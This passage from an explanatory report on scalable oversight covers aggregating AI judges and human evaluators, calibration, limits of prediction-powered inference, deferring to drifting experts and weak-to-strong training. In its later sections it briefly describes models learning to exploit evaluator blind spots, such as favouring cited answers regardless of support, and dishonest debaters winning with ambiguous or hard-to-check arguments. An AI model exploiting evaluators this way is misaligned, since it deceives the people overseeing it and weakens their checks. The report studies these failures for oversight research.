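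Before calibration, dropping judges improved accuracy. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, the best three judges were right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel of 38. The full panel's log-loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every answer a 50% chance. This is probably because the judges share errors, while the log-odds rule counts each of the 38 votes as separate evidence.

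After calibration the order reversed, and the full panel did better than the best five judges. The panel's log-loss on JudgeBench fell to 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the best five, and on RewardBench 2 it was 0.006, compared with 0.013. Yanran Li concludes that weak judges are worth keeping because their disagreement shows which items are uncertain.

These losses are suspiciously low. Each wrong label adds at least 0.69 to the total loss before averaging, so a loss of 0.016 means that at least 97.7% of the labels were right, up from 73.9% before calibration. Even majority vote, which was 70.4% accurate, reached a loss of 0.023. A calibration curve can't add that much information about which answer is better. Most likely, nearly all the true labels belonged to one class, for example because the data always listed the better answer first, and the curve learned to predict that class regardless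 of the judges' labels. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about how well weak judges perform.

The advice is sound in theory, because an extra judge could never make the best possible prediction worse if the requester knew exactly how the judges' votes relate to the truth. A judge who is right 30% of the time would then be as useful as one who is right 70% of the time. But 50 gold items are too few to estimate how the errors of 38 judges depend on each other, so a few good judges from different families are the safer choice.

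Asking one judge repeatedly does not replace a varied panel. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated verdicts add little when their errors are correlated, and Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Developers often need a system's average score more than a label for each output, and prediction-powered inference can combine a few expert labels with many cheap verdicts to estimate it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many verdicts the judge gives, n expert labels can be worth no more than

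n / (1 − ρ²)

expert labels without the judge. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the judged system, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best double the value of the expert labels.

The most useful judge that meets this condition shows why. Suppose the system and the judge are both right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects every wrong output and errs only by rejecting right ones. Half its rejections are then wrong, so ρ² is 0.44 and 100 expert labels are worth at most 180. With the evaluator in the earlier example, 100 expert labels are worth at most 179 for the older system but only 110 for the newer one. A majority vote of three such evaluators would raise the 110 to 126.

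The theorem has several conditions:

- The expert labels are a simple random sample of the outputs.
- The estimate of the average is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the outputs.
- Judging an output is about as hard as producing it. If checking is much easier, as with some proofs and programs, the judge can be right more often than the system and the limit no longer applies.

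More generally, if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, each expert label can be worth at most 2/ε labels. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes, the limit is four.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the gain was usually well below two. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the gain a little, but it stayed below two when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

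Without correction, a weaker judge can put better systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions with 84% accuracy, and two systems answer correctly whenever the judge does. One system is 90% accurate overall and the other 95%. The first matches the judge on 94% of questions and the second on only 89%, because each question that a system gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a disagreement. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply equally to crowd workers. If the majority of a crowd is right less often than the AI system, the crowd's labels are much less useful than the experts'.

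The theorem is about average scores, so it does not limit how much several evaluators can improve the label of a single output.

### Deciding when to consult a drifting expert

Expert time is scarce, and an expert's reliability can change during the day, so it matters which outputs the expert sees and when. Mou and colleagues built a system that learns from examples when to hand a case to a person.

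Its classifier has one score for each class and an extra score for handing the case to the expert, which it does if the extra score is the highest. In training, each example raises the score of the true class, and raises the extra score only if the expert was right. With enough data, this leads to the optimal rule of choosing the classifier or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. One version learns a separate extra score for each position in the sequence, and another uses the recurrent network described earlier.

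Besides CIFAR-10H, Mou and colleagues tested the method on two other tasks:

| Task | Measure | Ignoring time | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, general pattern of fatigue | AUROC | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department pattern | AUROC | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, steady decline | Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | Accuracy | 91.1% | 92.5% |
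| Hate speech, improvement with practice | Accuracy | 93.0% | 93.9% |

AUROC is the chance that a random case with a finding gets a higher score than a random case without it. The separate scores for each position did about as well as the network on the X-rays and slightly worse on hate speech.

No real expert took part in either of these tests. The researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue pattern, and they invented accuracy curves for the simulated hate speech moderator that would cross the classifier's accuracy. The moderator's chance of being right depended only on time, whereas a tired person probably makes most of their extra mistakes on hard cases. The only evidence from real people is the replay of 200 answers from each of three CIFAR-10H workers.

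The method is harder to apply when the AI system knows more than the expert. Training needs true labels for many cases, along with the expert's answers at different times, and scalable oversight lacks both. A system that is usually more accurate than the expert would also rarely consult them, so it would not notice when the expert recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest giving the expert a few extra cases to keep learning about them. They also warn that letting the model decide more cases reduces human oversight if the model is wrong. That risk is greatest when the expert's role is to check the model.

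### Training a stronger model on weak labels

Aggregation tries to make the labels more accurate, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation trains a stronger model on imperfect labels and relies on that model to be more accurate than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human evaluators and a large one in place of the more capable system. It measured how much of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on true labels was closed by training the large model on the small model's labels. If the small model is 60% accurate and the large one would reach 90% with true labels, a large model that reaches 75% with the small model's labels has closed half the gap.

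Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and the performance GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. It closed much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer.

A strong model can do better than its labels because it already has much of the knowledge the task requires, and random mistakes don't form a pattern for it to learn. But it can learn systematic mistakes. If evaluators always approve answers that cite a source, whether or not the source supports them, the model can learn to favor answers with citations.

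The two approaches work together, because combining several evaluators removes some of the random errors before training, and the strong model may then overcome some of the rest. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) found in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that combining several weak models that had read a debate between strong ones gave better supervision for training the strong model. But if the strong model learns to disagree with its labels, measuring it against those same labels would count its improvements as errors. The requester needs gold items from a better source to show that the model has surpassed its evaluators.

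### A blind spot that every evaluator shares

Aggregation can still help with errors that most evaluators miss, as long as evaluators reject these errors at least slightly more often than correct outputs. In the earlier example, each evaluator rejects 30% of subtle errors and 10% of correct outputs. The table shows the accuracy of the final labels if the requester knows these rates and uses the best aggregation rule. In the last column, evaluators reject subtle errors no more often than correct outputs.

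| Evaluators | Subtle errors rejected 30% of the time | Subtle errors rejected 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None (approve everything) | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Three | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| 25 | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92.5% |

With 25 evaluators, the best rule treats an output as wrong if about seven or more reject it, so a majority vote would miss most of the subtle errors. If evaluators cannot tell outputs with subtle errors from correct ones, the 7.5% of outputs with subtle errors will be mislabeled no matter how many evaluators vote.

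Aggregation can help because evaluators seldom have exactly the same blind spot. People with different training, or AI models from different developers, may notice different things, and a requester can recruit evaluators for this variety. But the middle column applies only if votes are independent. If the same few evaluators always notice the subtle errors and the others never do, the requester needs to identify those few, and judging evaluators by agreement with the majority would make them look like the worst. Evaluators who use the same AI assistant may also differ less in what they notice. Training the AI system on evaluators' approval favours whatever errors they still miss, so a panel that works well at first can become less useful.

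A few gold items can show which case applies. A random sample of 50 would contain at least one subtle error 98% of the time, and about four on average. If 25 evaluators vote on each item, those four errors would receive roughly 100 votes, enough to distinguish a rejection rate of 30% from one of 10% if the errors are of a similar kind. Evaluators who consistently reject these errors should get more weight, but if there are none, more votes of the same kind won't help.

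In that case, the evaluators need new information. AISI lists several ways to provide it, such as letting them question the AI system, discuss their judgements with each other, or watch one copy of the system criticise another copy's argument. These can expose errors that no evaluator would have found alone, but in earlier experiments that the agenda describes, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Discussion also makes the evaluators' votes depend on each other, so it is best to record each vote before and after the discussion. The first votes can still be used to estimate each evaluator's accuracy, and the gold items can show whether the discussion helped.
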